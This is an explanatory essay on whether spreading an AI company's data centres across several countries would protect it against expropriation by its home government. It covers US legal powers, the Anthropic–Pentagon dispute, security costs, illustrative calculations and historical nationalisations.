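# Spreading an AI company's data centres across several countries: protection against expropriation and its security costs

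## The proposal and what it would protect

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. It does so in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and a small number of them hold much of the company's value. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the contents of such a building include the chips, proprietary software, training data and trained models, and this concentration of value distinguishes it from the telecommunications sites that spies have long targeted. The concentration also makes the company easy to seize. If every site is in one country, that country's officials need to take over only a few known locations, and no other state can keep any of them out of reach.

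The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggested a partial remedy: the company could place a significant part of its data centres in other countries. The aim is to make expropriation harder. Expropriation is a government's taking of private property, either openly or by measures that leave the owner with the title but without the control or the value (indirect expropriation). Bostrom's main worry is the home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its incorporation and headquarters, which for most of the leading developers is the United States. A host government is the government of a foreign country where the company has a data centre. (Bostrom's own paper uses "host" for the home country, which can confuse a reader who moves between the two literatures.)

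### Training, weights and inference

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training produces these weights. Over weeks or months, chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, repeatedly comparing the model's output with a target or a score and adjusting the weights slightly. The finished weights are stored in a file. Inference means running the finished model, with chips using the weights to compute an answer to each request. Customers pay for inference, and developers also use a good deal of it in their own research.

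Both kinds of work need compute, the capacity of the chips to do these calculations. People in the industry often measure it by the electric power the chips draw, and the largest sites now need gigawatts. The difference between weights and compute affects every aspect of dispersal. Weights are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Each chip, however, has to be manufactured and can be in only one country at a time.

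### Bostrom's open global investment model

The data-centre idea is a small part of Bostrom's open global investment model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, the labour market and national security if people fully deployed it. In this model, one or more corporations develop AGI under rules that a government sets, and investors around the world can buy their shares. Bostrom regards the present situation as a rough approximation of this model. Other writers have proposed developing AGI through a state programme like the wartime Manhattan Project, a jointly run laboratory like CERN, or an intergovernmental consortium like Intelsat, which built an early satellite network.

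Bostrom describes an imaginary American company, AGI Corp, with several layers of protection. Private investors everywhere would buy its shares, as would sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% for any one country. Many influential people would then lose money if the US government took the company over. AGI Corp would also use the legal devices with which multinationals, such as oil and mining companies in unstable countries, make expropriation slow and costly. For example, holding companies abroad could own some of its intellectual property. Government leaders would pledge, at the start and periodically afterwards, not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes, ideally in laws and treaties.

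The list ends with a one-sentence suggestion that the company could make expropriation even harder by distributing a significant portion of its data centres across several countries, "to the extent practicable from a security perspective".

An appendix briefly explains how this would work. The company could move some assets offshore, including model weights as well as data centres, so that its home country could not seize everything on its own. A government that knew confiscation would not reach some important assets might be less inclined to try. Bostrom also raises the possibility of remote switches that would let a group of foreign countries halt data centres inside the United States, and mentions that host countries might, as a last resort, seize the sites on their soil if the US government broke its promises.

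The August 2025 version of the paper leaves the clause unchanged. In a new appendix, Bostrom compares property rights with international agreements as protection for foreign participants, and tentatively favours property rights. Roosevelt promised Churchill that "full cooperation" on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress cut the British off in 1946. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes property, and foreign shareholders can invoke it in American courts. For the greatest protection, Bostrom suggests, a company might combine several legal mechanisms with physical ones such as shared control of data centres. In his scheme, dispersal therefore supplements legal protection and is most useful when that protection has begun to fail.

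The paper contains little else on the subject. Bostrom does not say how large a "significant" portion is, which countries would be suitable, or whether the foreign sites should do training or inference. He also doesn't specify how secure a site must be, and if no foreign site is secure enough, the practicable portion is zero and the clause has no effect. The brevity is understandable, since Bostrom offered the whole model without a high level of conviction, as something to compare with the alternatives. But readers who want to know whether dispersal works have to supply most of the argument themselves.

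The paper compares AI companies with American defence contractors, which also depend heavily on a government that could take them over. The contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, where the jobs win them political support. Bostrom doubts that this would work as well for an AI company, because it would employ few people for its size and the public might blame it for unemployment. A data centre abroad wins no votes in Congress, so any protection it gives must come from being out of the American government's reach or from another government's interest in it.

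### What a frontier developer consists of

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, is a good example because it recently had to describe itself to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of a planned public share sale, gives Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its headquarters.

Most of the hardware Anthropic uses belongs to other companies. According to its IPO filing, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its main suppliers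 of compute are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, with SpaceX a large recent addition. The first three are hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that own most of the big data centres. Anthropic has spent years on software that allocates work among their different types of chip. It built the software to hold down costs and avoid dependence on one supplier, but such software would also be useful to a company that wanted to shift work between countries.

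If an AI company rents a data centre, a government that seizes it may be taking the building and chips from a landlord or cloud provider. The company owns a contract to use them.

The company's less visible assets are its staff, money and customers. Staff have knowledge that nobody has written down, and they can resign. Money is plentiful for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's funds at $131 billion, out of $141 billion raised. Customers provide the income that pays for the leases, but they have made no matching commitment, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that they can leave at any time. The table shows what happens to each asset when a company tries to spread across borders.

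| Asset | Can the company divide it between countries? | Can the company copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, though distance slows the links between them | No |
| Buildings and power | Yes, but each stays where the builder put it | No |
| Model weights | Little need: a site that runs the model normally holds a full copy | Yes, cheaply |
| Code and written methods | Yes | Yes, cheaply |
| Staff | Yes, if people will move | No |
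| Money | Yes | No |
| Customers | Many already live abroad, but the company does not own them | No |
| Legal control of the company | No | No |

Bostrom mentions moving both data centres and weights offshore, but the two protect against different losses. A copy of the weights abroad ensures that the company, or whoever runs the foreign site, still has the model after a seizure at home, though the home government also keeps the copy it took. By contrast, a company can keep chips and power out of the government's hands by putting them abroad.

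A company with data centres and subsidiaries in many countries still has one parent board, and whoever appoints that board directs the whole company. At Anthropic this power rests on two special classes of shares. One class lets a trust elect a majority of the directors. The co-founders' company will hold the only share of the other class, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Neither class has any claim on profits. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagined a government that takes only these controlling shares and leaves other investors' shares alone. The government might then owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hoped to go public. Porcaro presented this as a hypothetical and expected courts to be sceptical of it. But such a government would not need to enter any data centre, and the location of the buildings would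 matter only if people at the foreign sites could refuse the new board's orders.

### Seizure, regulation and taxation

Most government interference with companies is not expropriation, and AGI Corp would remain subject to the law of its home country. The government could forbid it to release a product, vet its technical staff to guard against espionage, or halt the development of more advanced AI models until the company met safety and security standards. In the full version of the model, Bostrom would have the government give up only the powers to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, and force foreign shareholders to sell.

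Countries could also still levy ordinary taxes. In a discussion below the later version of the paper, Bostrom accepted that a country might, for example, add ten percentage points to the tax rate on incomes above a trillion dollars, but said that rates approaching 100% would be confiscatory and incompatible with the model. Two American proposals from June 2026, both reported in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), fall on either side of this distinction. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres, which would raise the cost of doing business without changing who owns the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies.

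Much of the pressure on developers so far has stopped well short of seizure. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against an export control (a rule that restricts the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreigners), while the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The department was acting as a customer free to change suppliers. The export control was regulation, though a government could make such rules heavy enough to amount to indirect expropriation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action".

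The distinction is clearer in theory than it would be at a foreign site. If home officials cannot seize a data centre, they may also be unable to inspect it or switch it off. This is one reason to doubt whether such protection is desirable.

### Four threats

Seizure by the home government is the threat that Bostrom's clause addresses. Moving sites abroad changes the company's exposure to three others.

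A host government can seize data centres on its territory, but it can also put pressure on the company without seizing them. Brookings researchers note that local law may compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, and that the cost of relocating gives the host leverage in a diplomatic dispute. Each additional country exposes the company to another government with these powers.

Theft differs from seizure because the owner may not notice it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model while the company goes on running the original. Brookings counts foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders among the potential thieves. Standalone processors such as Nvidia's H100 are also vulnerable because they are small enough to smuggle.

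A military attack destroys capacity without transferring it to anyone. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Spreading sites across countries limits how much a company can lose in one strike, but it may put some sites within range of enemies who could not easily have reached them at home.

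Protecting against one of these threats can increase exposure to another. A site in a small, friendly country with weak defences might hinder a seizure by the US government but be an easy target for spies. A company therefore cannot judge its safety by the number of countries it operates in.

### Commercial reasons for building abroad

Companies already build AI data centres in many countries, largely for reasons unrelated to expropriation. Running inference near users gives them faster responses and lowers the cost of moving data. Training can more easily go where power is cheap and available. In the United States, connecting to the grid can take years in some regions, and several counties have imposed moratoriums on new data centres, although the country still supplies power to new sites faster than most. Some foreign governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies. The United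 Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can also invest sovereign wealth, which appeals to developers that depend on private capital.

Having sites in several countries is therefore no evidence that a company wants to avoid seizure. The inference would be especially weak in the Gulf, because the American president announced the agreements to build frontier data centres there in May 2025, and a home government that feared losing its hold on the industry would be unlikely to promote them. The arrangements inside the sites would be better evidence of a protective purpose: whether a foreign data centre holds the weights of the newest models, who employs its operators, and who holds the cryptographic keys the site needs to read the weights or run its chips (key custody).

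## How a home government can take control of an AI company

A government that wants control of an AI company can usually start with measures milder than seizure. In the United States, the options range from a dispute over contract terms to an act of Congress that makes the company public property. The table lists seven, from mildest to strongest.

| Measure | Legal power it needs | Who can stop it | What the government ends up holding |
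|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure through contracts | The ordinary freedom to choose suppliers, or a procurement law that excludes one | The company, by refusing; courts, afterwards | Better terms, or no product |
| Priority orders | Title I of the Defense Production Act | Congress, by letting the Act expire; courts, rarely | First place in the queue for an existing product |
| Compelled changes to a product | Broader and largely untested powers in Title I | Courts; staff who refuse the work | The model on the government's terms |
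| Equity stakes | The company's consent, and money or favours to trade | The board and shareholders; Congress, through funding | Shares, sometimes with votes or vetoes |
| Special taxes | An act of Congress | Either chamber; the president, by veto | Money |
| Direction of sites | A statute that permits it | Courts; Congress | Buildings, chips and any weights stored there |
| Full nationalisation | An act of Congress, and compensation | Congress; courts can raise the price | The company, minus the people who leave |

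### Pressure through contracts

Like any large customer, a government can demand new terms from a supplier, but it can back the demand with threats that no other customer could make. The main example so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

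In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which would have overridden both prohibitions. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

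Instead of carrying out that threat, the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and stopped using its products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the later court opinion, Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice by email the next day, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors also may not use Claude for Pentagon work. Before the deadline, the law professor Rozenshtein had pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to the department's systems and the other treated it as so essential that the government had to compel access.

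Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the second, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

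The court's reasoning could reach well beyond Anthropic, because any developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks has made a design choice that might disappoint a military customer. CCIA, a technology industry association, similarly complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what can count as a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant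 it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the department can keep excluding Claude.

The government gained little from Anthropic. The company kept its two prohibitions, and the Pentagon lost a product it had wanted to use with fewer restrictions. The pressure may have worked better on other companies. Rozenshtein noted reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Foreign data centres would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon wanted a change in the contract and could punish a refusal without acting against the company's data centres.

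### Priority orders and the Defense Production Act

Title II of the Defense Production Act of 1950 allowed the US government to requisition property, and would have been the obvious basis for seizing a data centre. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to a history of the Act by Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the president compel companies to act, while Title III lets the president offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including a power to collect information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order, since rescinded, to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights.

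The best-established power in Title I is the priority order, which lets the president require a company to perform a government contract before its other contracts. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, including for software. Rozenshtein explained that a priority order to an AI company would give the government priority for the service that everyone else buys. If compute is short, other customers wait. The government receives the model's answers, while the company keeps the weights and the chips and still decides what to build next.

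Title I also empowers the president to make companies accept contracts, and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions that the president thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. But it has used this power so little since the 1950s that nobody knows how broadly courts would interpret it. To control the distribution of a material, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing considerable hardship in the civilian market.

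Most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary and were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A stopgap spending law extended them to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that large majorities in both chambers passed the law and that it was signed in early September. A few of the Act's provisions have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

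A pending House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could issue priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The new condition might restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

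Congress let the temporary powers of the Defense Production Act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and for some weeks in late 2025, but revived them each time. A company would be unwise to count on another lapse, because presidents of both parties find the Act useful. In October 2026, President Trump invoked it to raise oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

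### Compelled changes to a product

Hegseth's threat went beyond priority, since the department already had access to Claude and objected to the conditions on its use. Rozenshtein distinguished two possible demands. The government could have insisted on the same model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, or ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks.

The legal difference depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Federal regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. On the first demand, the government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the model's weights or capabilities. Anthropic could reply that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government is asking for a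 new product. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was conclusive, but that the government had a slight advantage because the allocation power is worded so broadly.

Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product and courts have become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. In the nearest precedent, the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it in one of the cases. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, because the FBI relied on a weaker statute. Retraining also raises an unsettled question about free speech. If a developer's choices in training are a form of expression, an order to remove the model's refusals might compel the company to express values it rejects.

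A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth needed only a credible threat, since legal uncertainty alone can push a company to settle. Anthropic did not settle in February, though a smaller company with less money for lawyers might have.

### Equity stakes and special taxes

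A government can also become a part-owner. In 2025 the Trump administration took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants that Intel was already due to receive. It obtained a "golden share" in US Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving production out of the country. With a golden share in an AI company, a government could stop it from building data centres abroad while leaving almost all of the company's value with private investors.

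In early June 2026 Trump said he wanted to talk to AI companies about public stakes, and on 10 June he described a planned meeting with "12 or 15 executives" about giving something back to the public. At the start of July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), an opinion piece that quotes these reports, called the idea a demand for a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. OpenAI's was the only reported offer by then, and no transfer of shares had been announced.

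Such a stake needs the company's consent, but a government with many regulatory powers can put pressure on the company to agree. Buying shares at market price would be difficult without new money from Congress. The Pentagon's entire Defense Production Act request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $30.4 billion, less than the value of OpenAI's proposed 5% stake. *Pentagon's growing role as an investor draws new scrutiny on Capitol Hill* (Williams, 2026) reported in June that senators were proposing limits on the Pentagon's investments, and the House bill would set rules for equity purchases under the Act. An ordinary 5% holding would give the government dividends and some influence, but not the power to appoint the board.

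Special taxes are legally simpler but politically harder, because only Congress can impose them. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had imposed without Congress. Courts rarely overturn a tax just because its rate is high. But the Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named party without trial, so a tax would be legally safer if it applied to a whole class of companies, as Senator Warren's proposed levy on data centres would. A tax would give the government money but no control over the models.

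### Direction of sites and the 1952 steel case

The measures so far leave the company running its own machines. A government could instead decide what the data centres do, for example by reserving them for military work or giving their capacity to a more cooperative competitor. Because hyperscalers own most of the buildings, it might send the order to them and bypass the AI company. Officials would probably cite the power to allocate "facilities" under Title I, but that wording more easily covers assigning capacity to a task than taking possession of a site.

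The main limit on a president who tries to take possession of a company is a Supreme Court ruling from the Korean War. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government, so little changed inside the mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Eight weeks later, on 2 June, the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure.

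Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, weakest when Congress has expressly or implicitly opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. Truman's position was weak because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. The requisition title of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but the government's lawyers told the Court that its procedure was too slow for the emergency.

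A president who sent officials into a data centre today could not rely even on that title. But the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president take possession of a company's plant and operate it, paying fair compensation, if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that the armed forces need. Congress wrote this power for factories, and the government would have to persuade a court that access to an AI model counts as an article or material.

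*Youngstown* therefore protects an AI company against a president who acts alone, but not against a president and Congress acting together. Returning seized property would also help an AI company less than it helped the steel owners, who got their mills back in working order when the Court ruled. Officials who held a data centre for eight weeks could copy the model weights on the first day, and no judge could be certain afterwards that every copy had been deleted.

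### Nationalisation and the duty to compensate

If Congress authorized it, the government could take the whole company, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the amendment, so the government would probably have to pay for model weights and unpublished training methods too. It can also owe compensation for temporary control. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Court made the government cover a mine's losses from a period in 1943 when federal officials had taken it over to prevent a strike.

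Having to compensate the owners makes a seizure expensive, but not unlawful. Courts do not normally block an otherwise lawful taking if the owner can sue for the money later, and such suits can last for years. The compensation would be enormous, since investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion in March 2026. The owners and the government would also dispute the valuation date, because months of official threats could lower the share price before the seizure.

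This gives officials a reason to look for cheaper routes, such as seizing controlling shares, as Porcaro imagined. Another is to wait until the company needs help. In 2008 the insurer AIG accepted an emergency loan of up to $85 billion from the Federal Reserve, and the government received nearly 80% of AIG's equity. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in lease commitments could need similar help if its income didn't cover the payments.

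The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes full nationalisation in the United States as an option for a crisis. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, which the essay interprets as early contingency planning. The essay predicts that the government will first require information from AI companies, then attach conditions to the release of models, then draw the companies into classified work and direct some of their capacity. They would remain privately owned but come to resemble defence contractors. If this forecast is right, a company could lose much of its independence without any single act that a court would recognise as a taking.

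### What a seized laboratory would be worth

Even if the government takes control of an AI company, the company may quickly lose its value, according to jhallard, a former employee of a frontier laboratory, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The essay sets the legal questions aside and assumes that a determined government can change the law. It argues that a steel mill keeps making steel under new management, whereas an AI laboratory leads only as long as it keeps producing better models, and nobody has a reliable method for doing that. A few researchers hold much of the necessary knowledge, and many of them are already rich, care about the company's mission and can easily move to a competitor.

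The essay describes an imaginary case in which the government forces an AI company to remove a model's refusals. The company delivers the altered model, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late and start documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors notice that the government can requisition what they paid for, so the company's valuation falls and it struggles to raise money for its compute contracts. The government then rescues it in exchange for board seats and more classified work. Security clearances divide the staff, customers go elsewhere, and the company loses the usage data that helped improve its models, so the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

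The essay is a thought experiment. Each of its steps is plausible, but the one real confrontation has so far gone differently. Seven months after the Pentagon's designation, Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales in history. It warned investors about political risk, but the risk had not deterred them. This is only a partial test, because the government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude or took any part of the company. Still, it suggests that investors and staff can tolerate considerable official hostility, perhaps more easily when the company visibly resists.

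The argument also depends on how much the laboratory needs its people, and jhallard acknowledges that this may change, since frontier developers are trying to automate their own research. A laboratory that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure. A government would find it much easier to control one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work, because it can replace executives or threaten them with personal liability. The government might therefore do best to wait until more of the work is automated. The Cairo Review essay notes that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 about models coming closer to improving themselves without human help.

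A government may also not need the next model. The essay estimates that a seized model would fall behind the best commercial systems within about three months, which matters a lot in a contest such as cyberwarfare, where small advantages add up. But jhallard accepts that older models are good enough for some military purposes. A model that can find flaws in an opponent's software remains useful until the opponent repairs them, and reports in June suggested that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. For such work, the government needs the weights, enough chips and some competent engineers. And if the government's aim is to keep a dangerous model out of other hands, it may not matter that the laboratory develops new models more slowly.

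The threat that staff will resign protects a company most when the government wants to stay at the frontier of AI and still needs human researchers to do so. As AI takes over more of the research, that protection weakens and control of the chips that run the automated researchers becomes more important, so the location of the data centres would matter more than it does today.

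## How dividing capacity changes what a seizure yields

If the home government seized an AI company that had half of its chips in other countries, the company might keep some of the foreign sites running and stay in business. The government would gain less than if every chip had been at home, and officials who foresaw this might decide against a seizure. The host governments could also respond by withholding the sites' capacity from the home government or by seizing the sites.

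These effects depend on different conditions. The company keeps working capacity only if a foreign site goes on running for the old management, which requires a copy of the weights, electricity, spare parts, and operators who will ignore instructions from the seized headquarters. Reducing the government's gain is easier, because a foreign site that shuts down is useless to the new management. A response by the host countries depends on whether they are willing to act and whether what they take away matters to the home government.

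Because weights can be copied, a government that captures half the chips and one copy of the weights can run the whole model, though for fewer users or on fewer tasks at once. The company could prevent this only by keeping its newest weights out of the home country, but then half of its chips could not run its best product.

### An illustrative company

Some simple arithmetic shows how much protection dispersal might give. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has reliable estimates of the real ones.

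Suppose a company has half its capacity at home and one eighth in each of four host countries. If the home government seizes the domestic half, each foreign site has a 20% chance of continuing to run for the company. This figure is low because the home government has several ways to stop a foreign site from a distance. The expected surviving capacity is 4 × 1/8 × 20%, or 10% of the company's original capacity. If the four chances are independent, the probability of losing all four sites is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the company has about a 59% chance of keeping at least one.

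Assuming that the sites are independent is generous, because they probably run the same company software on chips from the same few designers, perhaps in buildings owned by the same cloud provider. One order from the home government might also stop them all. The table compares independent sites with two other cases. In the "partly shared" case, there is a 50% chance that a single measure stops every site. Otherwise, each site has a 40% chance of surviving. In the last case, all four sites survive or stop together.

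| Foreign sites still running | Share of original capacity | Independent | Partly shared | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% | 56% | 80% |
| One | 12.5% | 41% | 17% | 0% |
| Two | 25% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| Three | 37.5% | 3% | 8% | 0% |
| Four | 50% | 0.2% | 1% | 20% |
| Average surviving capacity | | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average is the same in all three cases, but the chance of keeping anything falls from 59% to 44% and then to 20%. Adding countries helps little if the sites share a weakness. Spreading the company's foreign half over ten hosts would raise the chance that at least one site survived to 89% if the sites were independent, but in the partly shared case that chance could not exceed 50%, however many hosts it used. A company would gain more from using different suppliers, landlords and legal systems for its sites.

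Each host can also seize the site on its own territory. If the chance of this is 1% a year in each country and seizures are independent, the chance of at least one is 3.9% a year and about one in three over a decade. Each site holds only an eighth of the capacity, so the expected loss is 0.5% of the total a year. If all four hosts would instead act together or not at all, the company has a 1% chance each year of losing half its capacity at once.

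These figures allow a rough comparison with keeping everything at home. On average, dispersal saves 10% of capacity if the home government acts, but loses 0.5% a year to seizures by hosts. It therefore reduces average losses only if the yearly chance of a home seizure is above about 5%. A company that put the chance at 2% would lose more capacity than it saved, unless dispersal also made the home government less likely to act. Lowering that 2% to below about 1.7% would be enough. In this example, a small deterrent effect is worth more than the capacity that survives a home seizure. These averages don't reflect that a company may fear losing everything much more than losing an eighth, which is a further reason to disperse.

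### When a smaller gain deters

Whether dispersal deters a government depends on what the government wants. Let W be the value to the government of the weights and anything else it can copy, K the value of all the company's chips, and C the cost of the seizure, including compensation, court battles and lost investment. If everything is at home, the seizure is worthwhile when W + K is greater than C. If half the chips are abroad and the new management cannot use them, it is worthwhile when W + K/2 is greater than C.

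Dispersal therefore changes the decision only when C lies between those two amounts. If the weights are worth 20 and the chips 80, dispersal deters a government whose costs are between 60 and 100. If the weights are worth 80 and the chips 20, the range shrinks to between 90 and 100. These ranges are somewhat optimistic, because a government that takes fewer assets may also owe less compensation.

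Foreign sites would hardly deter a spy agency that wanted a model only to search for software flaws. They would matter more to a government that wanted to run millions of copies of the model, or to use automated researchers to build the next one. If a government wanted to stop the company from using a dangerous model at all, a partial seizure would fail. That could discourage the attempt, but it could also push officials to act against the foreign sites. Officials might also act before those sites open, since large data centres take years to build in full public view and a government that expects its power to shrink has a reason to use it early.

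Governments in Latin America and Africa faced a similar calculation when they nationalised foreign mines and plantations in the decades after the Second World War. The political scientist Theodore Moran argued in *Nuevo trato a las materias primas* that the result depended on who controlled the stage of production that was hardest for a newcomer to enter. Bolivia nationalised its tin mines after the 1952 revolution but still had to send its complex ores to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled. Those owners were meanwhile developing rival sources in Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia. In copper and oil, extraction was itself the hardest stage to enter, and the producing countries did much better. Chile's share of the profits of foreign copper companies rose from 16% in 1930 to more than 60% in the 1960s, before any nationalisation.

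By Moran's reasoning, if an AI company keeps its researchers and training sites at home and runs only inference abroad, a seizure by the home government would still capture the part that is hard to replace. To reduce the government's gain substantially, the company would need to keep something abroad that officials could not quickly rebuild, such as an important research team or a very large cluster of chips.

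Companies can also try to deter a seizure by giving other countries a stake in the outcome. The copper companies in Chile had financed part of their expansion with loans from American, European and Japanese lenders. The CIA estimated that more than $350 million was outstanding and predicted that President Allende's government would have to pay more for the mines than it had intended if it wanted to keep its credit rating. Allende publicly promised to honour the loans, but Chile paid no compensation to Anaconda and Kennecott, two of the three American copper companies it nationalised in July 1971. A home government could similarly promise host countries uninterrupted service while dispossessing an AI company's shareholders.

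### A company split by a control dispute

The current dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, shows what can happen when legal control and physical capacity end up in different countries. Dutch authorities intervened in Nexperia's management in autumn 2025, and officials appointed by a Dutch court now oversee the company. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had previously come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China. The Chinese business began looking for other sources of wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026, work at the plant had resumed.

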